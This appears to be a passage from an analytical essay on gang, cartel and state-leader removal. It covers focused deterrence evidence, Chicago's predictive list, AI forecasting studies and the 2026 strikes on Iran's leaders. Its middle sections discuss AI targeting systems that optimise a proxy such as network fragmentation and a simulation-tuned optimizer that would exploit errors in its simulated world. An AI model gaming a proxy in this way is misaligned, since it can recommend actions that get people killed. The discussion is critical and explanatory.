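*Design-based inference for generalized network experiments with stochastic interventions* (Chattopadhyay, Imai and Zubizarreta, 2023) reanalysed the data to see how students responded to their own invitation or a close friend's. An invitation made students 14 percentage points more likely to wear an anti-conflict wristband and 7 points more likely to talk about conflict. Its estimated effect on cases of conflict was zero, so the programme would have looked like a clear success if judged by wristbands alone.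 The paper also estimated that inviting more of a school's referents would tend to raise awareness but would not reduce conflict. These results make the original finding about referents less secure but don't refute it, since that finding concerned whole schools.

Other comparisons are mixed too. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes a health trial in Honduras that compared people chosen at random, people with the most ties, and friends of randomly chosen people. Choosing friends worked best for one of two behaviours. In *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018), Chin, Eckles and Ugander used the New Jersey data and other datasets to argue that choosing friends may sometimes do no better than choosing at random, or even do worse. Wilder and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which recruiting a few more people at random can work better than mapping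 the network. That is sensible when an extra peer leader needs a half-day of training and a modest payment, but police can't compensate for a poor map by arresting more people at random.

Some programmes recruit people for their local reputation, without calculating centrality. New York's Cure Violence programme enlists "credible messengers" to discourage shootings. *Do Cure Violence Programs Reduce Gun Violence?* (Avram, Koepcke and colleagues, 2024) links the programme to 14 per cent fewer shootings.

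### Pressure that depends on violence

Police can also leave a group in place and change what it gains from violence. This approach, called focused deterrence, began in Boston in the mid-1990s, when researchers found that a small number of gang members, already well known to the authorities, drove most youth homicides. Police and community workers told the gangs that a shooting would bring the full attention of police and prosecutors, and offered to help anyone who wanted to leave gang life.

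The condition matters because pressure that stays the same whatever a gang does gives it no reason to stay peaceful. Suppose a gang gains 4 from attacking a rival and loses 6 to police pressure whether or not it attacks. It ends up with −2 if it attacks and −6 if it doesn't, so it attacks. Doubling the pressure changes these figures to −8 and −12, and attacking is still better by 4. Now suppose the gang loses 2 to police pressure if it is peaceful and 8 if it attacks. It ends up with −2 if it is peaceful and −4 if it attacks, so it stays peaceful, even though it then faces less pressure than before.

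The most detailed recent evidence comes from Baltimore, which launched such a programme in its Western police district in January 2022. The district had 18 criminally active groups with an estimated 615 to 735 members, about 2 per cent of its population. At weekly meetings, officials identified people likely to shoot someone or be shot. A detective, an outreach worker and a community member then typically warned the person together and offered services such as housing assistance and temporary jobs. The police sought to arrest people they suspected of gun violence.

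Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale*, compared small police areas in the district with weighted averages of similar areas elsewhere in the city that did not yet have the programme. Over 18 months, the number of people shot or killed fell by about a third and carjackings by about 40 per cent, with no sign that the violence had moved elsewhere. Total arrests did not change, but arrests for serious violent crimes rose by 81 per cent.

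Baltimore's homicide rate fell by roughly 60 per cent between 2022 and 2025, but the Western district's programme can't account for most of that fall. Over the whole period, the rate was about 25 per cent lower than a comparison with other large cities would predict, and the effect in the Western district accounts for only about a fifth of that gap. The programme's later expansion may explain some of the rest.

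Several of the researchers helped the city run the programme, and three were being paid for it. Kapustin and Chalfin had no such ties. The programme combined threats, arrests, services and appeals from community members, and the study could not identify any one of them as the main cause.

Evidence from other places supports the same conclusion. Kapustin and colleagues summarise a 2026 review of 50 evaluations, in which crime fell by an average of 23 per cent compared with places or people outside the programmes. The fall was smaller, at 16 per cent, in the nine randomised trials, most of which dealt with individuals rather than whole groups. *Focused deterrence strategies and crime control*, an earlier review, also found smaller effects in more rigorous studies. The 23 per cent average is therefore probably too high, but the evidence for some benefit is strong.

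Keeping a programme going is harder. Baltimore had tried focused deterrence twice before, in the late 1990s and in 2014–15, and both attempts collapsed after promising starts. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (2026) notes that programmes elsewhere have persistently struggled to follow the design and to last.

### Conditional repression of cartels

The political scientist Benjamin Lessing applied a similar idea to cartels in *Making Peace in Drug Wars* (2017), which compares Colombia, Mexico and Brazil. He argues that traffickers fight the state to influence how it treats them, for example by intimidating officials into leaving them alone. If the state cracks down on every cartel equally, a cartel gains nothing by avoiding violence. Under conditional repression, the state keeps some pressure on all traffickers but hits the violent ones much harder.

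One of Lessing's examples is Rio de Janeiro, where a "pacification" programme began in 2008. Police announced in advance which neighbourhoods they would occupy, which gave traffickers a chance to leave or hide their guns instead of fighting. Armed clashes and killings by police fell sharply, but the programme broke down in the following decade and violence returned.

Castillo and Kronick's model of truces supports the idea, since in the model, punishing only the cartel that breaks an agreement makes peace easier to keep. But the real-world evidence comes from a handful of cases in which many other things changed, so it is much weaker than the evidence for focused deterrence in US cities. Lessing's theory also mainly concerns fighting between cartels and the state, while most of the killings in Mexico's drug war came from fighting between traffickers.

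The policy is also hard to carry out. The police must know who committed an attack, because otherwise a cartel could stage one to provoke a crackdown on its rival. Cartels might also respond by hiding more bodies. And a government has to defend being more lenient toward peaceful traffickers, which opponents can easily describe as a deal with criminals.

### Fewer recruits or more arrests

Cartels survive arrests partly because they keep recruiting. In *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (2023), Rafael Prieto-Curiel, Gian Maria Campedelli and Alejandro Hope used data on homicides, missing people and imprisonment to model how cartels grow by recruiting and shrink as members go to prison, die in fights with rivals or drop out. They estimated that Mexican cartels had 160,000 to 185,000 members in 2022 and needed 350 to 370 recruits a week to avoid collapse.

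They then projected that by 2027 deaths would rise by 40 per cent from their 2022 level if nothing changed, rise by 8 per cent if the state doubled arrests, and fall by 25 per cent if it halved recruitment.

These figures are stronger evidence for prevention than against arrests. In this model, doubling arrests leads to more deaths than in 2022 but about 23 per cent fewer than if nothing changed, so arrests do not backfire. Doubling arrests and halving recruitment also may not be equally difficult or expensive, and the model doesn't show how to halve recruitment.

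The membership estimates are uncertain because cartels keep no public register. The researchers inferred the numbers from deaths, disappearances and arrests, and the total depends on how many of these they assumed involved cartel members. It is also unclear who counts as a member. A full-time gunman, a teenager paid to watch a road and a farmer forced to grow poppies all work for a cartel in some sense, so comparing cartels with ordinary employers, as newspapers did, can be misleading.

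A more important limit for the kingpin strategy is that all members count the same in the model, with no leaders and no fights over vacancies. The model can help explain why arresting many ordinary members may not be enough, but not what happens after a boss is arrested.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets these cases beside the removal of cartel leaders in Mexico. "Contested market" means that rivals could fight over territory or trade.

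| Case | Action | Contested market | Replacing the people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican cartel leaders | Removed one at a time | Yes | Often several rival candidates | Fairly strong that local homicides rose |
| New York gangs | Removed many at once | Yes | Harder, as deputies and followers went too | Fairly strong for about 18 months |
| Hate organisations on Facebook | Removed hundreds at once | Only for attention | Hard to regroup on Facebook | Good for Facebook, weak beyond it |
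| HIV peer leaders | Enlisted many | No | Not needed | Moderate for a benefit, weak that AI chose better |
| New Jersey students | Enlisted many | No | Not needed | Good for awareness, weak for less conflict |
| Baltimore groups | Warned and helped many, arrested some | Yes | Mostly not needed | Fairly strong, with support from other cities |

Police in New York and Baltimore reduced violence even where gangs had territory to fight over. In both cities, they dealt with many members of a group and did not need to find the one person whose loss would break up the network.

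Arresting more people at once might not work in Mexico. The largest New York takedown caught 120 people, less than a thousandth of the estimated membership of Mexico's cartels. A raid large enough to remove a whole gang in Harlem might remove only one local cell of a cartel and leave the rest able to fight over that cell's territory. None of these studies compared removing one person with removing many in the same setting. Thomas and Wahedi suggest that a sudden mass removal could provoke more backlash than a gradual one.

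## Why would an AI system misjudge the response, and could it learn not to?

A program that looks for key people can calculate how far a network would break up without someone. Police need to know how many more or fewer people will get hurt if they arrest that person. An AI system that judges harm by how far the network breaks up can recommend an arrest that gets people killed, even if its map of the network is perfect.

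### The score and the effect

Let C(G) be the size of the largest connected component in network G, and C(G − i) its size once person i has gone. A dismantling program might calculate

score(i) = C(G) − C(G − i)

The police need to know

effect(i) = expected harm if they remove i − expected harm if they don't

As before, the arrest backfires if its effect is positive. In the smuggling ring, arresting the broker scores 11 − 5 = 6 and arresting any other member scores only 1, so the optimizer would choose the broker. But if the two crews then go to war, this is the most harmful arrest available, causing 12 − 2 = 10 extra deaths a year. Arresting another member might change nothing.

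The broker scores highly because the two crews depend on one person to deal with each other. For the same reason, nobody can settle their disputes after the arrest, so a high-scoring arrest can lead to more deaths. But the crews might give up smuggling instead, so police can't correct the ranking by simply reversing it.

On a fixed map, removing a member can never make the largest component bigger, so no arrest scores below zero, the score for arresting no one. A program that maximises this score will always choose some arrest over none, however dangerous the arrests are.

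The word "expected" matters too. Suppose removing a leader has a 90 per cent chance of preventing 20 deaths over the next year and a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that kills an extra 400 people. The expected effect is

0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 400 = +22

The removal will probably save lives, but on average it costs 22. A system that forecast only the most likely outcome would recommend it.

### When a measure becomes a target

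Goodhart's law is the tendency of a useful measure to fail once people optimize it. The economist Charles Goodhart described it in 1975. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from French colonial Hanoi, where officials who wanted fewer rats paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways that measures fail, all of which could affect a system that targets key people. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise these failures.

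In regressional Goodhart, the measure is related to the goal but not identical to it, so picking the person with the highest score partly selects for a large gap between the two. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better than average but unlikely to be the best. Similarly, the person whose arrest would fragment a gang most is unlikely to be the one whose arrest would save the most lives.

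Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization reaches cases unlike those in which the measure seemed reliable. Police might find that violence falls slightly whenever a gang loses a few street dealers, but that pattern is weak evidence about what happens when an arrest splits the gang in two. In Mexico, Calderón and colleagues found a clear local rise in killings after the loss of leaders but not of lieutenants.

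In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal move together without one causing the other. For example, a town may have both scattered gangs and few killings because its drug trade is small. Scattering the gangs in a town with a large trade won't shrink the trade, so it may not reduce killings.

In adversarial Goodhart, people manipulate the measure being optimized, as they did in Hanoi. If a boss sends a messenger to every meeting, as A1 did in the network of nine, the messenger gets the high score instead of the boss.

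Optimizing a poor measure can be useless or actively harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large, which is described by the tail of the gap's distribution. A long tail makes harm more likely. The gap between fragmentation and deaths plausibly has a long tail, because most arrests change little while a few precede wars like the one in Sinaloa.

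### Learning from past arrests

A system could skip the measure of breakage and learn from records of what happened after earlier arrests. But police don't time arrests at random. Suppose they usually catch leaders whose groups are already falling apart. Killings in such places average 10 a month before the arrest and 7 afterwards, but would have fallen to 5 without it. A model trained on these records would correctly forecast 7 killings a month after the next arrest of this kind. It would also make arrests appear to prevent 3 killings a month, when they actually add 2.

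Even a correct estimate can become wrong when the policy changes. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made this criticism of the models governments used to plan economic policy. The models relied on relationships estimated from years when people expected the old policy, but people behave differently when they expect a new one.

The truce model from Castillo and Kronick shows how this could happen with arrests. In the earlier illustration, a boss keeps a truce as long as the chance of still being in charge next year is above about 83 per cent. Suppose the records come from years when that chance was 90 per cent and truces survived. A system trained on those records learns that an arrest does no harm, which is true only while arrests are occasional. It recommends many more arrests, which cut the chance to 80 per cent, and bosses all over the country start attacking one another.

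A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who believed economic forecasting was impossible because people would act on any forecast they trusted. Other scholars replied that a forecaster can, in principle, find a forecast that comes true after people react to it.

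For example, suppose police send more patrols when a system forecasts more killings, so that

killings = 16 − 0.6 × forecast

A forecast of 15 killings leads to heavy patrols and 7 killings, while a forecast of 5 leads to light patrols and 13 killings. A forecast of 10 leads to 10 killings.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions affect people, but warns that accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, if two factions hear that the police expect a war between them, both might buy guns, and the war follows. A forecast of peace would also have come true, so scoring the system on accuracy alone does not favor the peaceful outcome.

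In the example of the factions, the number of deaths is the right thing to measure, but the forecast still changes it. This problem is therefore distinct from Goodhart's law, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also points out.

Retraining can make the problem worse. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a loop in which a system's predictions change the world and the system is then trained on data from that changed world. If police watch the people a system picks out, they will record more of those people's ties, and the same people will look even more central the next time.

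### The best of many guesses

Suppose a system estimates how many deaths each of 100 possible arrests would prevent in a year, but none of the arrests would actually make any difference. The estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 deaths, so most are within 10 of zero. But the system recommends the arrest with the highest estimate, which will be about 25 deaths prevented, on average, even though the arrest would prevent none.

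This is called the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the system compares more options. The best of 10 estimates is about 15 fewer deaths, and the best of 1,000 is about 32. The Mafia study by Darmadi and colleagues had about 58 million possible sets of five people to choose from. If a system had to estimate deaths for each set, it would have many chances to make an error that makes a set look better than it is.

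There is a standard correction. If the true effects average zero and vary with a standard deviation of 5, while the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the best guess at the true effect is the estimate multiplied by

5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2

An estimate of 25 fewer deaths then becomes 5. If removing leaders raises deaths on average, the correction should pull the estimate towards that increase instead of towards zero. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart, a similar problem, is the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat because it can be corrected this way. But the correction requires knowing how large the errors are, and analysts can't easily learn that for arrests nobody has made.

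### Counting for long enough

Suppose killings in a town run at 10 a month and would have stayed there. Police remove a gang leader. Killings fall to 8 a month for three months while the gang is in disarray, then rise to 13 a month for nine months while its factions fight.

| Months counted | Deaths without the removal | Deaths with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 24 | 6 fewer |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | None |
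| 12 | 120 | 141 | 21 more |

A system that scores each removal after three months would learn that this one worked and might then recommend another. If the second removal cuts killings from 13 a month to 11 for three months, the system would record six more lives saved, even though the town would still have more killings a month than when the campaign began.

Delays vary in practice, and a count that stopped a month after Zambada's arrest would have missed the open war in Sinaloa. A short window can also make a good policy look bad, as it would have for the heaviest viewers of hateful content on Facebook if measurement had stopped after the first few weeks.

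But a longer window lets more unrelated events affect the count, and it makes police wait longer to find out whether they made a mistake.

### Chicago's list of individuals

Chicago's police used a real system of this general kind to single out individuals. It began in 2012 and became known as the Strategic Subject List. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built it with help from federal grants.

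The system was designed to estimate who was likely to be murdered, not to break up gangs. It used a network of people whom the police had arrested together. The first version counted how many of a person's fellow arrestees had later become homicide victims, and how many victims were one step further away in the network. Police then reviewed the scores and chose 426 people for the list in March 2013.

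*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated that version. The police had left some people with high scores off the list, so the researchers could compare listed people with similar people who were not listed. Over the following year, being on the list made no clear difference to people's risk of being shot or murdered. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month from April 2013. But the researchers found falls at least as large when they pretended that the list had started in any of the previous six months, so the decline had begun without it.

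In the one result that stood out, people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. Police attention might have provoked violence, but Saunders and colleagues think it more likely that detectives used the list to find suspects, as the police department had told the researchers. They found no convincing sign of a backfire but could not rule one out. The result is based on nine arrested people from the list and five from the comparison group, and the date of the shooting was available for only five of the nine.

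The list's poor results had a simpler cause than any reaction by gangs. A score showed who was in danger but not what police should do. Commanders received no specific instructions, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the presentations that researchers observed at the meetings. Most districts just told officers to make contact with the people on it. The list also included only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year, so even successfully protecting everyone on it would have prevented few murders.

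The system still grew, and 399,412 people had a score by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Anyone the police had arrested in the previous four years received a score, even for a minor offence or without a conviction, while a gunshot victim with no arrests did not. One district commander guessed that about 95 per cent of people with scores were gang members or associates, but the police had confirmed gang membership for 16 per cent.

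Later versions counted arrests for violence as a sign of risk. If being on the list made an arrest more likely, the system could have raised the scores of people it had picked out, as in the loop that *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes. Neither the police nor their evaluators tested versions 2 to 5, so nobody checked for this. By the time the study of version 1 came out, the department was already using version 5. It then left the scores unchanged for more than two years, and ended the programme on 1 November 2019.

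### How well AI predicts what interventions do

The Chicago system used simple statistics, and current language models are far more capable. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies and asked them to forecast the results. The models had no internet access, and the results came out after their training data ended.

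GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, performed best, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions from 21 papers. That would be $53 if monthly incomes had a standard deviation of $1,000. Its average squared error was 47 per cent lower than that of a forecaster who always predicted no effect, and 29 per cent lower than that of GPT-5.1, an older model, on the same questions.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that should have contained the result 80 per cent of the time, and for five of the six models they did so 75 to 83 per cent of the time. Wider ranges generally came with larger errors.

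Cartel arrests are harder to forecast than the results of Vivalt's studies, almost all of which were randomised trials with detailed plans. One question was how a pricing change would affect the chance that a visitor to a shop bought something. A few papers also accounted for much of the forecasting error. A model that is accurate on average won't help much if it misses the few arrests that start wars.

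*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of how a whole community responds to new rules, using five policy changes on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform where users can add corrections to posts. Models predicted whether various kinds of activity would rise, fall or stay about the same, compared with a projection of earlier trends. GPT-6 Astra was right 70 per cent of the time for the first two weeks and 63 per cent for the second and third months, while 12 people averaged 51 and 49 per cent. With only 20 questions for each period, the gap between 70 and 63 per cent is about one question, so it doesn't show that later effects are harder to predict.

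Fan and colleagues also had the models set up a simulation of daily activity on the platform. The simulated rises and falls barely matched the real ones, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.16. So a model that correctly forecasts more violence after an arrest might still get the timing wrong.

### Simulated people

Some researchers have a language model play every person in a simulated society, then test interventions on that society. The results often point in the right direction. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated groups discussing foreign policy, and the effects had the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) simulated 13,835 users, who engaged more with news when their feeds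 contained more of it. An experiment on real people found the same effect, though it is an unsurprising one.

The size of an effect is harder to predict. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested models on two vaccination trials. In the Swedish trial, a small payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants the researchers used as a benchmark. Four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

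After training on data from a small part of the trial, the models predicted the share of people vaccinated in each group much more accurately. But their estimates of the payment's effect mostly matched whatever effect happened to appear in that small sample. As with the invented police records, a model can predict what happens after an intervention without correctly estimating how much the intervention changed it.

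Choosing the most lifelike simulation may not help, because resemblance to real people is a proxy for accurate estimates of effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data on 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment on climate attitudes. They compared several ways of instructing language models and picked the one whose simulated answers came closest to those of real people. That choice made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. The models also greatly overestimated how much people act on their beliefs, which would be a serious flaw in a simulation of gang members who talk about revenge.

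These simulation studies mostly used older or smaller models than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may do better. Training can also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data from 210 past experiments, and its simulated answers in new studies came 26 per cent closer to those of real people. But this measures how closely the answers resemble real ones, which Li and Ji found to be a poor guide to how well a model predicts effects.

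Adding more agents to a simulation reduces the error from simulating only a sample of people, but not the error from agents who don't behave like people. Hut and Masoero (2026) distinguish these two errors in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*

*PolicySim* (2026) describes a system that automatically adjusts a social platform's interventions to score well in a simulated society. A similar system for arrests would search for the strategies that worked best on simulated gangs, including any that worked only because the simulation was wrong.

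### A model that has read the research

A capable model could avoid these mistakes. It could read every study of decapitation, in English and Spanish, and learn that killings tended to rise after Mexican cartels lost top leaders. It could check whether a group has an accepted successor, whether rivals might attack, and whether a truce depends on one person. It could simulate thousands of ways the group might adapt and choose the option with the fewest expected deaths over two years, whether or not it broke up the network. It might often recommend leaving a leader in place.

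An AI system would also be competing with people, who have a poor record. Governments pursued the kingpin strategy for years without good forecasts of its effects. Vivalt makes a similar point about economic policy, where AI forecasts only have to beat the guesses officials would otherwise rely on. If a government used a model's forecast to avoid one disastrous arrest, that could save hundreds of lives.

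This reply answers several of the objections. Developers can measure deaths instead of fragmentation, lengthen the measurement window and correct for picking the best of many estimates. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough. The remaining difficulties mostly come from a lack of evidence, which a more intelligent model would face too.

An AI system would have few cases to learn from. In the example where a removal usually prevents 20 deaths but sometimes starts a war that kills 400, it does more harm than good if the chance of war is above about 5 per cent. Calderón and colleagues studied 18 leader removals. If the chance of war were 10 per cent, there would still be a 15 per cent probability of seeing no wars in 18 removals, so even 18 peaceful cases couldn't show that the risk was low enough. Training on cases from other countries and from militant groups would add data, but it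 requires assuming that they all respond alike.

Existing data are also confounded, since a quarrel inside a cartel may cause both a leader's arrest and the war that follows. A model may detect this and widen its range of forecasts. More records with the same flaw won't remove the confounding, but the model could help researchers find better comparisons, such as the close elections Dell used.

Much of the network is hidden, so a model could generate many versions of the map, each with different missing people and ties, and test an arrest on all of them. This would be better than relying on one map. But if the arrest prevents deaths in some versions and starts a war in others, there isn't enough information to predict which would happen.

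Finally, criminals can adapt to the system. One faction could feed the police information that makes a rival look like the best target, much as the Chapitos reportedly delivered Zambada to US authorities. Perdomo's proof means such reactions don't make accurate forecasting impossible in principle. But a system that learns from experience needs many rounds of feedback, and people may die in each round.

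### What a recommendation should include

A recommendation should start with a forecast of what will happen if police do nothing, then give the same forecast for other options, such as arresting the leader later, arresting many members at once or using focused deterrence. For the town with 10 killings a month, the forecast might be 120 deaths over the next year if police leave the leader alone and 141 if they remove the leader, with a range for each. The count should cover all killings, whoever commits them, even in distant parts of the group's territory. Police should fix the period and the area in advance, so that nobody can choose them later to make the result look good.

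Someone independent should keep the forecast and score it when the period ends. A simple comparison is whether it came closer than a forecast of no effect, the baseline that Vivalt used. For the chance of a war, a common score is

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if a war starts and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.01 if there is no war and 0.81 if there is one, so a system that keeps missing wars will build up a bad score.

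Police can score only the forecast for the option they choose, because they never see the result of the other. If they remove the leader and 141 people die, the forecast for the removal was right, but nobody can check the forecast of 120 deaths if the leader had stayed. Police should therefore also record and score forecasts when they decide to hold back, and keep records of failed attempts to remove a leader. Researchers could then compare those with successful attempts, as Johnston did.

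Tests on past cases can find bad systems more quickly, but only if the outcomes weren't in the model's training data. In the vaccination study by Batistoni and colleagues, one released model estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, the published figure, which may have been in its training data. Developers who use a simulation should also check that it gives similar results with different models and wordings. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) warns that a pattern in a simulated society doesn't show which rule produced it, so a simulated gang war after an arrest is not evidence that the vacancy left by the arrest caused it.

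Chicago's experience suggests not changing a version of the system or expanding its uses until someone has evaluated it. The Chicago Office of Inspector General also recommended limiting who can see the scores, training the people who use them and treating arrests differently from convictions. A good forecast about a gang is not evidence that any particular member has committed a crime.

Forecasters could start with the capture of Meza Flores in November 2026. They could record now how many people they expect to die in Sinaloa's violence over the next year and how likely they think his group is to split. The outcome would show how well the forecasters, human or AI, had anticipated the response. It would not show whether capturing him was the right decision, since nobody will see what Sinaloa would have been like with him free.

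## What happens when the targets lead a state?

A state has laws, ministries and an army that can carry on without any one person, so killing its leader may change less than killing a cartel boss. But nine states have nuclear weapons, and misjudging how one of them would respond could lead to far more deaths than a cartel war.

### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, searched newspaper archives for attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They excluded coups, as well as plots that never led to an attack, and found 298 attempts. In 251 of these, the attacker used the weapon, and 59 leaders died.

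Jones and Olken compared countries whose leaders died in these 251 attacks with countries whose leaders survived, as Johnston later did for insurgents. Luck often decides whether a leader survives. In 1939, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded, because bad weather had stopped him flying to Berlin and he had a train to catch. Jones and Olken checked whether the two groups differed on eight characteristics of the countries and leaders, including democracy, war and the leader's time in office. Only population differed clearly.

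The table shows how outcomes a year later differed when the leader died instead of surviving.

| Situation before the attack | Difference when the leader died | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy | Fairly strong |
| Democracy | No change in the form of government | Fairly strong |
| War with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year | 25 points less likely to continue | Weak |
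| Conflict with 25 to 999 battle deaths a year | 33 points more likely to intensify | Weak to moderate |
| No war | No clear difference in the chance of a new war | Moderate |

The effect on autocracies was still visible after ten years but had largely faded after twenty. The effect on large wars is unclear in the post-1945 data, which contain few such wars.

These figures compare a death with a narrow escape, and a leader who escapes may crack down on opponents. Jones and Olken therefore also compared both groups with similar years in which nobody attacked the leader. As with Johnston's similar check, this comparison is more speculative. It suggests that killing an autocrat raised the chance of democracy by 13 points and that failing lowered it by about one. Only about a quarter of attacks succeed, so the average attack would change the chance by

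0.25 × 13 − 0.75 × 1 = 2.5 points

The results are a poor guide to what happens when a foreign air force kills a leader, because most of the attackers acted alone and their usual weapon was a gun. Jones and Olken also find that in countries at peace, conflict increased after both successful and failed attacks, perhaps because some attacks were the start of a war. Their example is the American attempt to kill Saddam Hussein just before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The attack on Iran's leaders in 2026 also started a war.

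### The campaign against Iran's leaders

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. They had agreed while planning the war that Israel would hunt Iran's leaders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*. The first attack killed Ali Khamenei, who had been supreme leader since 1989. It also killed the defence minister, the head of the armed forces, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards (the military force that protects Iran's political system) and at least a dozen other senior figures.

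By late March, the Israeli military had counted more than 250 other "senior Iranian officials" killed since that attack. Outsiders can't easily check how senior the dead were. In Pakistan, news reports often overstated the rank of people hit by drones.

In early March, Israel also bombed the headquarters of the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader. The members survived because they had met online. They chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who had been badly injured in the first attack.

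The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that more militant subordinates had often replaced the officials Israel killed. After a month of bombing, senior Israeli officials described the Iranian government as battered but stable.

### What the software did and what people decided

Israeli officials credit a new, classified AI platform with finding clues to the leaders' whereabouts and behaviour in large amounts of intelligence. Locating people this way is a separate task from deciding whom to look for, and choosing the most prominent targets needed no algorithm, since anyone could name Iran's supreme leader or its defence minister.

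Software might have mattered more in ranking less familiar officials. Social network analysis, which includes the centrality measures described earlier, could have helped identify advisers whose influence exceeded their official rank. But no public evidence shows which measures Israel used, how it ranked anyone or whether a high score led to a strike.

People decided on the strategy. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they had considered attacking Khamenei's inner circle before the June 2025 war with Iran. They held back because Israel and the United States had agreed to put Iran's nuclear programme first. In 2026, senior officers from both countries included the attack in their war plan. Israel had good intelligence on the group both times, so better information doesn't explain the change.

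There is also no public evidence that a program recommended killing Iran's leaders or that anyone asked one to forecast how the government would react. The campaign is therefore not a known case of an AI system misjudging the response. If there was a misjudgment, the people who chose the strategy made it.

Software can still influence strategy by making killings easier. Ariel Levite, a security expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that Israel has turned assassination into a strategy when it should be "an occasional operational necessity". Using a running total of dead officials as a proxy for success could encourage this, because the total rises with every successful strike whether or not the war is going well.

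The American military used a different system, Maven, which Palantir supplies and which helps staff identify and process targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), it helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

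If outdated intelligence caused the Minab strike, the error was about what was at the target, not about how Iran would respond to losing its leaders. There is no public evidence that Maven selected those leaders as targets.

### The case that the campaign succeeded

The bombing left Iran much weaker. *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* (Al-Shalchi, 2026) reports that the attacks destroyed its small air force, its air defences and almost all of its navy apart from small speedboats. They also damaged its missile and drone programmes.

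The loss of so many commanders may have made it harder for Iran to fight back. In *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*, Sharifi describes six military appointments, made within 48 hours in August, that filled gaps left by the war. The first attack had come more than five months earlier, but some of the appointments only confirmed people who were already doing the job, so those posts had not been empty all that time.

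President Donald Trump argued that the killings had already achieved regime change because Iran's leaders were "all very different" from those at the start. A stronger version of this argument is that new leaders may change a government slowly. Anand Toprani and Dillon Prochnicki point out in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (2026) that the Soviet system survived Joseph Stalin's death in 1953, but within three years his successor had denounced him and released prisoners. By that standard, it is too early to judge whether the killings will change Iran's government.

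Iran also signed an interim deal with the United States in June, which suggests that it still had someone able to negotiate after the killings.

The weakness in this case is that bombing destroyed the ships and aircraft, and the two countries could have bombed them without killing the supreme leader. The benefit of killing leaders is whatever it added to the bombing. The killings may have disrupted Iran's response, but nobody has measured how much.

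### The case that it failed

Israel's aims included ending the threat from Iran's missiles and allied militias, keeping Iran from building a nuclear weapon, and weakening its government enough that it could fall. By December 2026, the government was still in power and its hardliners were stronger.

The deal signed in June soon collapsed in a dispute over who controlled the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil exports, according to CNA's *Hormuz Strait to remain shut until US meets interim deal conditions* (2026). In August, Mojtaba Khamenei gave senior posts to long-standing allies. Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards during the 1980s war with Iraq, took charge of the Supreme National Security Council. Hossein Taeb, a cleric who had led a crackdown on protesters in 2009, took over the Guards' volunteer street force.

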